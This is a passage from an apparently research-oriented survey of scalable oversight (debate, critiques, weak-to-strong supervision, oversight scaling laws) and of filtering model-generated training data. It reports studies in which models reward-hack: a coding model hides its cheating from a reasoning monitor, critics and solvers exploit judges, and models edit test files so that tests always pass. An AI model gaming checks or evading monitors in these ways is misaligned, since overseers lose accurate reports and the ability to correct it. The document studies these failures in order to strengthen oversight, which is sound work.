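*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes policies and evaluators as "often converging on shared blind spots". The two studies it cites give only partial support. Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimisation shrank when the verifier received fresh labels. The other study used a monitor that read a coding model's written reasoning. When training began to penalise what the monitor found, the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. That is a serious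 failure of oversight, but it happened because the policy learned to evade the monitor, not because the two drifted together. Shared drift is a reasonable worry about methods like Mutual-Taught, but nobody seems to have measured how common it is.

A developer can detect drift by keeping some source of judgement out of the loop. Ye and Benton returned to the expert for every check, and Zhou and colleagues relied on their fixed evaluator, which had a correlation of 0.82 with human scores. Such a source also needs protection. In the driving study, the experts could change their scores after reading the judge's explanations. This may correct human mistakes, but it can also lead the experts to adopt the judge's errors. The team therefore froze the labels on its test cases and kept those cases out of the revisions.

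## Helping weaker judges supervise stronger models

Ye and Benton could always go back to an expert that judged the work well, but some work is too hard for anyone available to check. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise models on work that their supervisors can't fully evaluate unaided. Most of the methods use help from models as capable as the one being supervised, so the supervisor must also decide how far to trust that help.

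### Testing oversight with a known answer

Researchers can't tell whether an oversight method works on a problem whose answer nobody knows, so they test it on tasks that experts can do but the supervisor can't. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. The model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts or an answer key then score the result.

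In their first experiment, people chatted with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of specialised exam questions. Others were about long stories and came from QuALITY, the dataset used in Wen's study. People had five minutes to answer each QuALITY question.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
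| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The assistant's help was useful because people could check some of it. On QuALITY, they asked the assistant for a quotation and then looked for it in the story. On MMLU, they had less to check its answers against and sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident. When the group's vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right only 81 per cent of the time.

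The experiment was small, with four people per task. Bowman and colleagues had excluded a fifth person from each group, who did better alone than the model. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor wouldn't have. They didn't train a model on the participants' answers.

### A single critique

A judge can also read a critique, in which another model points out a possible error in the proposed answer. A judge who couldn't have found the suspicious step may still be able to check it.

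Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge received only the proposer's solution and argument.

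They scored the judges by macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers the judge accepts. Macro-F1 averages that score with the equivalent score for rejecting incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

Adding a critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of the five model pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 points and its false negative rate barely changed. Reducing false positives is more useful than reducing false negatives if the verdicts are to serve as rewards.

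The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked its objection. In both unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. In one of these pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. It summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it. Neither condition was met in either pair, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

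Verdicts after a full debate matched those after the opening statements 94 to 99 per cent of the time, so further argument added almost nothing. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a shorter procedure with one answer, one critique and one verdict. They labelled answers but didn't train a policy on the labels.

A weaker model's criticism can help a stronger model if the stronger model decides how to use it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* reports a test on two years of AIME competition problems. The critic alone solved 40 per cent of the problems, and the stronger model alone solved 71.67 per cent. After revising its answers in response to the critiques, the stronger model reached 75 per cent, a gain equivalent to two problems in 60. This method improves the answers but doesn't give a weak supervisor a reliable way to tell which ones are right.

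### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two equally capable models defend opposing answers, and a judge who may be unable to solve the problem decides which model argued better. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

That assumption can fail if a debater builds a long argument whose flaw nobody can find, not even an honest opponent who knows the conclusion is wrong. Theorists call this the obfuscated argument problem. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a design called prover-estimator debate made progress on it. One side breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Proofs about such designs apply to formally defined problems, and it is hard to tell whether their assumptions hold for something like a research plan.

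*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent human test, with 507 people across five versions of the experiment. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, and about half started with a false belief about it. In the basic version, people then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among people who instead questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

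This is decent evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it beats other kinds of advice. The debate group started about 10 points lower and finished about 9 points higher. With 80 to 90 people in each group, a final difference of that size could easily be chance. The researchers also had the adviser defend the false statement as often as the true one, whereas Elasky and colleagues let their adviser defend its own answer.

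Combining several people's verdicts after the debate, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not raise it further.

Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic. Reading the debate tended to strengthen that belief, so accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with true beliefs and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with false ones. However, an instruction to believe something may not work like a real belief, and the model may simply have been following the instruction.

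### Debate as a training reward

A judge that does well on fixed debates could still fail once models train to win them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a judge model supplies the reward.

They trained a single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with the smaller Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange. If six accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

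Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less accurate and the share of correct solutions fell. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the solver stayed near its best accuracy.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

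The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues consider the lack of a decline more important than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even when prompted to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned to object to nearly everything, because it was rewarded only for objections. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training made the solver more accurate but taught the critic to win with spurious objections.

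Letting the solver reply to the critic helped when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic, which had been trained to win, often invented errors when facing this weaker judge, and a reply gives the solver a chance to expose them. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals, but their critics had not been trained to win.

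The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the new problems by itself, not far below the trained solver. Kenton and colleagues also warn that persuasive but wrong arguments may be harder to detect on subjective tasks than in mathematics.

### Breaking the work into parts

A judge who can't assess a whole piece of work may be able to assess its parts. Leike and colleagues used this idea in 2018 when they proposed recursive reward modelling. People train assistants on small evaluation tasks that they can judge, then use those assistants to judge a more capable model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the result as a recursive structure in which increasingly capable reward models help train increasingly powerful systems.

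For the leap-day billing bug, one assistant could list every place where the code charges a customer, and another could test each one. The engineer would then check their reports instead of reading the whole program.

This works only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole and together cover everything that matters. If the first assistant overlooks monthly plans, the engineer can check everything on its list correctly and still miss that the patch breaks them. Small errors also add up. Suppose a patch is sound only if 20 claims are true, and the engineer judges each one correctly 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of judging all 20 correctly is only about 67 per cent.

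Process reward models, which score individual steps of reasoning, are the best-tested methods related to this idea, and developers have used them in training. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, notes that the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and code. A step in mathematics can often be checked immediately, but open-ended work by agents often has no such steps. There is much less evidence for the full recursive scheme, and the review considers it premature to rank process reward models, the recursive scheme, and debate for agents in real use.

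Kenton and colleagues tried the simpler approach of making the solver present its work in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. But the judge still gave one verdict on each solution, so the experiment tested the format, not the effect of checking each step separately.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

All of these methods try to improve the judge's verdicts. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a strong model could learn the right behaviour from verdicts that stay flawed. The weak supervisor sees only the task and gets no help. The method relies on the strong model already knowing how to do the task, so the verdicts only have to show it which task to do.

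The OpenAI team trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on those labels, and trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling. Like Ye and Benton after them, they reported the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 90 per cent, a student that scores 75 per cent has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

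Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest student with the smallest supervisor typically recovered about 25 per cent of the gap. This rose to nearly 80 per cent when the researchers also rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors were almost useless to much larger students. Training a series of intermediate models, each on labels produced by the one before, worked better there.

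The method did worst at reward modelling, the task that matters most for keeping verifiers up to date. Students trained to predict which ChatGPT responses people preferred usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They measured only how well the students predicted preferences, and didn't train a policy against those predictions.

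A student can do better than its supervisor if it doesn't learn all of the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, which surprised the researchers. But when the gap in ability was large, students often began to fit the mistakes before finishing one pass through the data. Goel and colleagues investigate whether complementary knowledge also helps explain why students outperform their supervisors, since a student that is less accurate overall may still know things its supervisor doesn't.

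The experiment may have been easier than the real problem. The large models' pretraining data already contained plenty of human-level work on these tasks, but it wouldn't contain superhuman work. Future models will also be very good at predicting how people think, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than the large models copied a small model's mistakes.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, applied a related method to reinforcement learning. A cheap, fallible labeller judged most responses. A detector that read the model's internal activations flagged suspicious responses, and a trusted labeller judged those. At the detector's most sensitive setting, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34 per cent for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 14 per cent for one with 405 billion.

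This is one of the few results in which oversight worked better on larger models, but it depended on training the detector on the right data. At a setting that caught 90 per cent of deceptive responses, a detector trained on the same kind of data wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of a Llama model's honest responses, while detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7 to 14 per cent. For a Qwen model, the rate rose from 1.9 per cent to at least 43 per cent, which would send far too many honest responses to the trusted labeller.

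### Judging in different fields

Sandwiching tests need problems that are harder for the judge than for the model it supervises, with reliable answers and a reliable account of what went wrong in flawed solutions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built *FindTheFlaws* for this purpose. It contains long solutions in fields including medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts checked the solutions and marked the errors in most of the flawed ones. The researchers asked eight models whether each solution was flawed and, if so, where the error was.

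| Material | Errors identified by the best model | Errors identified by human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam solutions | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Surgery solutions, by sentence | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| Lojban solutions, by sentence | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Arguments about Python programs | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | 40.1% | 26.4% |

The human figures aren't equally hard to match, since the one for medical exams comes from a single clinician and the one for surgery from a vote of three. The last row is the most worrying for critiques and debate, because it suggests that judges often miss bad reasoning when they agree with its conclusion.

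Whether one model can judge another depends on the field. OpenAI's o3-mini was good at finding errors in science solutions but very poor at finding them in law. A judge can also reach the right verdict without knowing why it is right. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at identifying the error. Such a judge may be rejecting solutions based on cues that a stronger policy could learn to avoid.

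Recchia and colleagues didn't have weak models supervise strong ones, but their results show which tasks could be used to test this, such as those where Llama 3.3 70B was clearly worse than a second model that was in turn worse than the experts or the best model. The models are old by late 2026, and several already matched or beat the human experts, so testing current models will require harder material.

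### How the capability gap changes oversight

Judges catch fewer errors as generators get stronger, but that doesn't show how quickly assisted oversight weakens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. They gave each side a skill score on the Elo scale used in chess, which makes the overseer's chance of winning

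P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((M − O)/400))

where O is the overseer's score and M is the other model's. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent of the time.

These scores measure skill at one particular game. To relate them to general ability g, Engels and colleagues fitted a line with a flat section at each end:

- below g₁, skill = E₁
- between g₁ and g₂, skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁)
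- above g₂, skill = E₂

A model whose ability g is below g₁ is too weak to play properly, and above g₂ extra ability no longer helps. Between these thresholds, performance rises with slope α, which can differ between overseers and the models they oversee. If α is larger for overseers, oversight gets easier as both sides improve together. The values of g are Chatbot Arena scores, which reflect what people like as well as what models can do.

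In debates over questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters had about the same skill scores as weaker ones. Stronger debaters therefore didn't make the judge's task harder, at least for the models tested. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, the judges' scores also barely rose with capability.

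Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which in turn oversaw the next. The chain works only if every step succeeds. With the best number of steps, they estimated a 51.7 per cent chance of success for debate across a 400-point gap in general ability. The estimates for three other games were between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent, and all four estimates fell as the gap widened.

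Debate's lead is misleading, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. At a 400-point gap, the estimate for debate is barely better than guessing. The estimate also assumes that the fitted lines continue unchanged, and it comes from models that Engels and colleagues prompted to play but didn't train. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that training could change the estimate in either direction, since their critic kept the judge accurate for longer but also learned to exploit the judge.

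## Filtering generated training data

Debates and critiques can help a judge evaluate a single difficult answer. Developers who build a training set from model outputs may have millions of answers to judge, but they can tolerate some wrong verdicts if the answers they keep are good overall and the remaining mistakes don't harm the next model.

### How developers divide the checking

As in reinforcement learning, models answer prompts and verifiers score or reject the answers. Developers then select a set of answers with few duplicates and a sensible mix of topics, and train the next model on it.

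NVIDIA's model report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes using different verifiers for different tasks. For chat, a reward model picked the best of several replies. For GPU code, programs compiled each candidate, tested its numerical results and timed it, and the fastest correct version went into the dataset. A judge model filtered the science examples. For software repairs, fixed rules removed records in which, for instance, the agent edited code but never ran a test.

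To filter a set of translated safety examples, a program translated each one back into English and dropped it if the meaning had changed too much. This removed 10 to 15 per cent of them. Staff then read the highest- and lowest-scoring translations to check whether the filter was removing real failures.

Cost largely explains this division. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, and one from a frontier model less than a cent. Models now write most answers for instruction training, but leading developers still pay for human preferences, and people still create the benchmarks and their correct answers.

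### The share of kept answers that are correct

Suppose a share p of a generator's answers is correct, and the verifier has a true positive rate t and a true negative rate s. It accepts a share p × t of all answers correctly and a share (1 − p) × (1 − s) by mistake. The share of kept answers that are correct is therefore

p t / (p t + (1 − p)(1 − s))

The table applies this to two generators. The true negative rates come from the drop Gupta and Joshi report for one judge when it evaluates stronger generators, and the other rates are assumed.

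| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before filtering (p, assumed) | 60% | 80% |
| True positive rate (t, assumed) | 90% | 97% |
| True negative rate (s, measured) | 68% | 17% |
| Correct answers kept, per 1,000 written | 540 | 776 |
| Incorrect answers kept, per 1,000 written | 128 | 166 |
| Correct after filtering | 81% | 82% |

The stronger generator makes half as many errors, but its filtered data is hardly cleaner. Rewriting the formula in terms of odds, the number of correct answers for each incorrect one, shows why:

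odds after filtering = odds before × t / (1 − s)

The judge raises the odds that an example is correct from 1.5 to 4.2 for the weaker generator, a factor of 2.8, but only from 4 to 4.7 for the stronger one, a factor of 1.17. To cut the stronger generator's errors from 20 to 10 per cent of the data, the judge would have to catch 57 per cent of them instead of 17 per cent. A second judge would multiply the odds by its own full factor only if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, which they usually aren't.

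A dataset that is 18 per cent wrong can still be useful. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) analysed a simple model that learns yes-or-no labels from unlimited generated data. The model ends up getting every label right if the generator's error rate is below t / (t + 1 − s), and every label wrong if the rate is above it. The error rate is below this breakdown point when more than half of the kept labels are correct. The breakdown point is 74 per cent for the first judge in the table and 54 per cent for the second, so both generators' error rates are well below it.

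The result holds because correct labels outnumber wrong ones among similar examples. Errors concentrated in one kind of example may be the majority there even when they are rare overall.

Feng and colleagues also trained models to compute properties of matrices and to summarise news. Models trained on unfiltered outputs did worse than the model that generated them, but training on outputs selected by some imperfect filters produced models that did better. When Llama 2 wrote the summaries, selecting them with the stronger Llama 3 worked less well than selecting them with Llama 2 itself.

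### How errors pass to the next model

The formula counts all wrong answers equally, though some do far more damage than others. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one with the numbers and the target and the other with the test. A model could solve the puzzle or edit either file so that the test passed anyway.

The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 190 of these (roughly 1.2 per cent) had passed by cheating, for example by making the test always return "true". The dataset was still excellent by the formula's measure, since almost 99 per cent of it was correct.

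Models fine-tuned on the filtered data still almost never cheated. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning, using the same test as the reward, and cheating rose sharply within 100 steps. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in over 96 per cent of its attempts. The same reinforcement learning did not teach it to cheat without the fine-tuning stage.

Removing the cheating solutions before fine-tuning kept the cheating rate near zero. The model solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy tested. This required an exact check of every solution, but only once, before training began.

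Cheating spread from a few bad examples only because the reinforcement learning stage rewarded the trick they demonstrated. Even then, Llama-3.1-8B didn't adopt it. But many developers would use the same test to filter the data and to reward the model, and such a filter lets through exactly the errors that the reward will later reinforce.

The cheating also carried over to other tasks. On the HumanEval exercises, a monitor classed 3 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's passing programs as cheating before any of this training and 38 per cent after it. Most of the file-editing tricks were no use there, so the model wrote the expected outputs of the visible tests into its programs instead.

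Commercial models have inherited less harmful habits in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, rewards for a "Nerdy" personality made a verbal tic more common. Outputs with the tic then entered fine-tuning data, and a search of the data for GPT-5.5 found many examples. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that internal audits found some of the models writing training data occasionally promoted nationalistic narratives, which an answer checker wouldn't catch. NVIDIA removed examples containing phrases such as "our nation".

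Some traits may pass from one model to another through text that shows no sign of them. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Training another model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference transferred even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

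No reader could filter this out by looking at the content, but the effect seems fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied the same phenomenon in sequences of numbers. The effect depended on the settings of LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to a model, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. The cheating puzzles are a better reason to worry about generated data.

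### Why recycled outputs become narrower

A dataset can get worse even if every answer in it is correct. Suppose a model uses an unusual proof technique in 1 per cent of its solutions, and the next model trains on 100 solutions sampled at random from the first. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them uses the technique. If every later model trains only on its predecessor's outputs, a lost technique is unlikely to return.

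Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, express the general limit using mutual information. I(X; Z) measures how much a model Z contains about the task X. If each model learns only from the one before, then

I(X; Z_next) ≤ I(X; Z_now)

so retraining can at best preserve this information. A signal S from outside, such as a test or a fixed judge, raises the limit to

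I(X; Z_now) + I(X; S | Z_now)

where the added term is whatever S contains about the task that the model lacks. This is only a ceiling, so an outside signal makes improvement possible without guaranteeing it. Nor does the first inequality rule out all gains from self-generated rewards, because a model can get better at using information it already has.

Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge on its own previous verdicts, in a closed loop with no fixed criteria. The judge accepted fewer answers each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers never changed. Its criticisms looked plausible in every round, so the drift could not be detected from within the loop.

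Filters add outside information to the training data, but they can also narrow it, because judges reject a larger share of correct answers on hard problems. At the rates Gupta and Joshi report, a filter given 1,000 correct solutions from the hardest quarter of problems and 1,000 from the easiest would keep 510 hard ones and 994 easy ones. The next model would train on a much easier mixture than the generator produced. Developers can limit this effect by selecting a fixed number of examples from each level of difficulty.

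Over many rounds, the model also picks up the verifier's biases. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple statistical model. Filtering helps at first because it removes noise, but each round also pulls the estimate towards the value the verifier rates most plausible.

Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's preferred value is 11 and the first estimate is 7. If each round halves the distance to 11, the estimates run 7, 9, 10, 10.5, 10.75 and so on. The estimate reaches the true value in the second round and moves further from it in every later round. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimates converge, but they still converge to 11.

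Yi and colleagues found similar early gains in a small image generator that started from 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of filtered retraining, it had an error score of 21.17, against 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Retraining without a filter made the images much worse. The best verifier had been trained on the 60,000 images, so the generator indirectly received information about them. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator's performance plateaued early or declined.

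These experiments retrain a model almost entirely on its own outputs, which leading developers don't do. Lambert judges that these developers largely avoid collapse by mixing in human data, using several different models as generators, removing duplicates and filtering strictly.

### Filtered data against random data

*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team tested whether filtering training data works better than selecting it at random. The team had an in-house model write whole software projects from specifications. Fixed rules removed crashes and empty outputs, leaving 19,050 records. The same model then acted as an evaluating agent, inspecting and scoring each project. The team trained Qwen 3.6 Turbo on three versions of the data.

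| Training data | Records | Score at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.41 |
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Projects the evaluator scored 8 or more | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| All records | 19,050 | 24.75 |

The random selection alone raised the score by 10.2 points, and filtering added another 1.9. Using all the data raised the score further but required more training. The evaluator is therefore most useful when a developer can train on only part of the data.

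The 1.9-point gain from filtering may also be partly due to chance. When the team trained on all the records, the score went from 23.14 to 21.15 and then to 24.75 at successive checkpoints, and both changes are larger than that gain. At the first checkpoint, the model trained on filtered data also scored slightly lower than the one trained on a random selection.

A filter only has to keep bad answers out, so it can work without ranking answers well. When the team compared evaluators, DeepSeek V4 Pro picked the best of several projects 54.5 per cent of the time and Qwen 3.7 Plus 67.3 per cent. But the projects each would have kept were about equally good, passing on average 61 and 60 per cent of their tests respectively. The comparison is rough because each set had fewer than 130 projects, but it agrees with Feng's finding that the stronger model isn't always the better selector.

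### How many expert labels an audit needs

Developers need to know t and s to use the formula, but published checks of judges often leave them out. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) used a judge to filter 4,413 records of agents at work, keeping 2,871, and checked it by giving 100 of the records to a second judge, which agreed on 91 per cent. This agreement shows that the verdicts don't depend much on the choice of judge, but it doesn't show that they are correct.

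*Probe to Act* (2026) made a better comparison, between a judge's verdicts on web-browsing tasks and the results of programs that checked the actual outcome. The verdicts matched the programs' results 83 per cent of the time, but that figure doesn't determine how much of the kept data would be correct. If half of the attempts had succeeded, a judge with 83 per cent accuracy could accept every success and 34 per cent of the failures, and about 75 per cent of the kept data would be correct. It could also reject every failure and 34 per cent of the successes, and all of the kept data would be correct.

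A direct audit avoids the problem by having experts check a random sample of the kept data. The number of labels needed is about

n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / m²

where q is the expected error rate, m is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. For an error rate of 18 per cent, as in the stronger generator's filtered data, a margin of 2 points takes about 1,420 labels. At 15 minutes each, that is 355 hours of expert time.

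The calculation assumes that the experts are always right. If the true error rate is 18 per cent, an auditor who misses a third of the errors will report about 12 per cent, and more labels won't correct the bias. With 1,420 labels, the auditor would report a range of 10.3 to 13.7 per cent, which doesn't include the true rate.

Developers can correct for the errors their auditors miss by hiding known errors in the sample and counting how many the auditors catch. If auditors miss a third of errors, about 340 planted errors would be enough to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points. Dividing the observed 12 per cent error rate by the share caught would then give a true error rate of roughly 17 to 19 per cent. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the generator's own, the corrected rate will still be too low. If auditors also flag correct answers as wrong, developers need a second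 correction to lower the estimate.

### Where to spend expert checks

Experts find more errors per hour if they check answers that are likely to be wrong, such as those on which two judges disagree. Suppose 10,000 kept answers include 1,800 errors, and two judges disagree on 1,000 of the answers, half of which are wrong. Checking 200 of the disputed answers would find about 100 errors, compared with about 36 in a random 200. But the other 1,300 errors are in answers that both judges accepted, so experts who check only disputed answers will never see them. They also can't estimate the error rate of the whole dataset from the disputed answers alone.

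Random checks are better for discovering problems that nobody expected. In the puzzle data, a random sample of 250 solutions would have contained at least one case of cheating about 95 per cent of the time. A single case can be enough if it reveals a pattern that a program can search for. Khalifa and colleagues note that comparing the files before and after an attempt would catch all the tampering in their puzzles. NVIDIA also went from audits to keyword filters, although a list of phrases will miss the same message when it is worded differently.

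Reviewers should check some rejected answers, because an audit of the kept data can't show which correct answers the filter threw away. They should also check answers near the cut-off. NVIDIA's check of the highest- and lowest-scoring translations could show that the filter worked on clear cases, but not that it worked on the doubtful ones in between.

### Why some checks must stay outside training

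Developers have to keep some expert labels as a fixed standard that neither the generator nor the judge learns from. They will be tempted to use every label to improve the judge, but its agreement with those labels would then no longer show how accurate it is on other answers. Khalifa and colleagues could see that cheating was spreading while the training reward kept rising only because they had kept the true reward out of training.

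Expert labels also become a less reliable measure of a filter's quality if developers use them to choose between filters. Suppose developers try 20 filters, each of which leaves errors in 18 per cent of the examples it keeps, and measure each filter on 400 expert labels. If the sampling errors are independent, the filter that scores best will appear to leave errors in only about 14 per cent. Measuring that filter again on fresh labels would expose the mistake.

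Yang and colleagues expect people to move from judging individual outputs towards setting objectives and running independent audits. They recommend separately measuring the policy's ability, the accuracy of its feedback and the quality of the generated tasks.

Li and colleagues stress that an outside reference has to stay stable. This applies more to the criteria for judging answers than to the answers in the audit. Labelled answers from last year's generator may contain few of the errors that this year's generator makes, so developers need to keep drawing new answers and have experts judge them by the same criteria.
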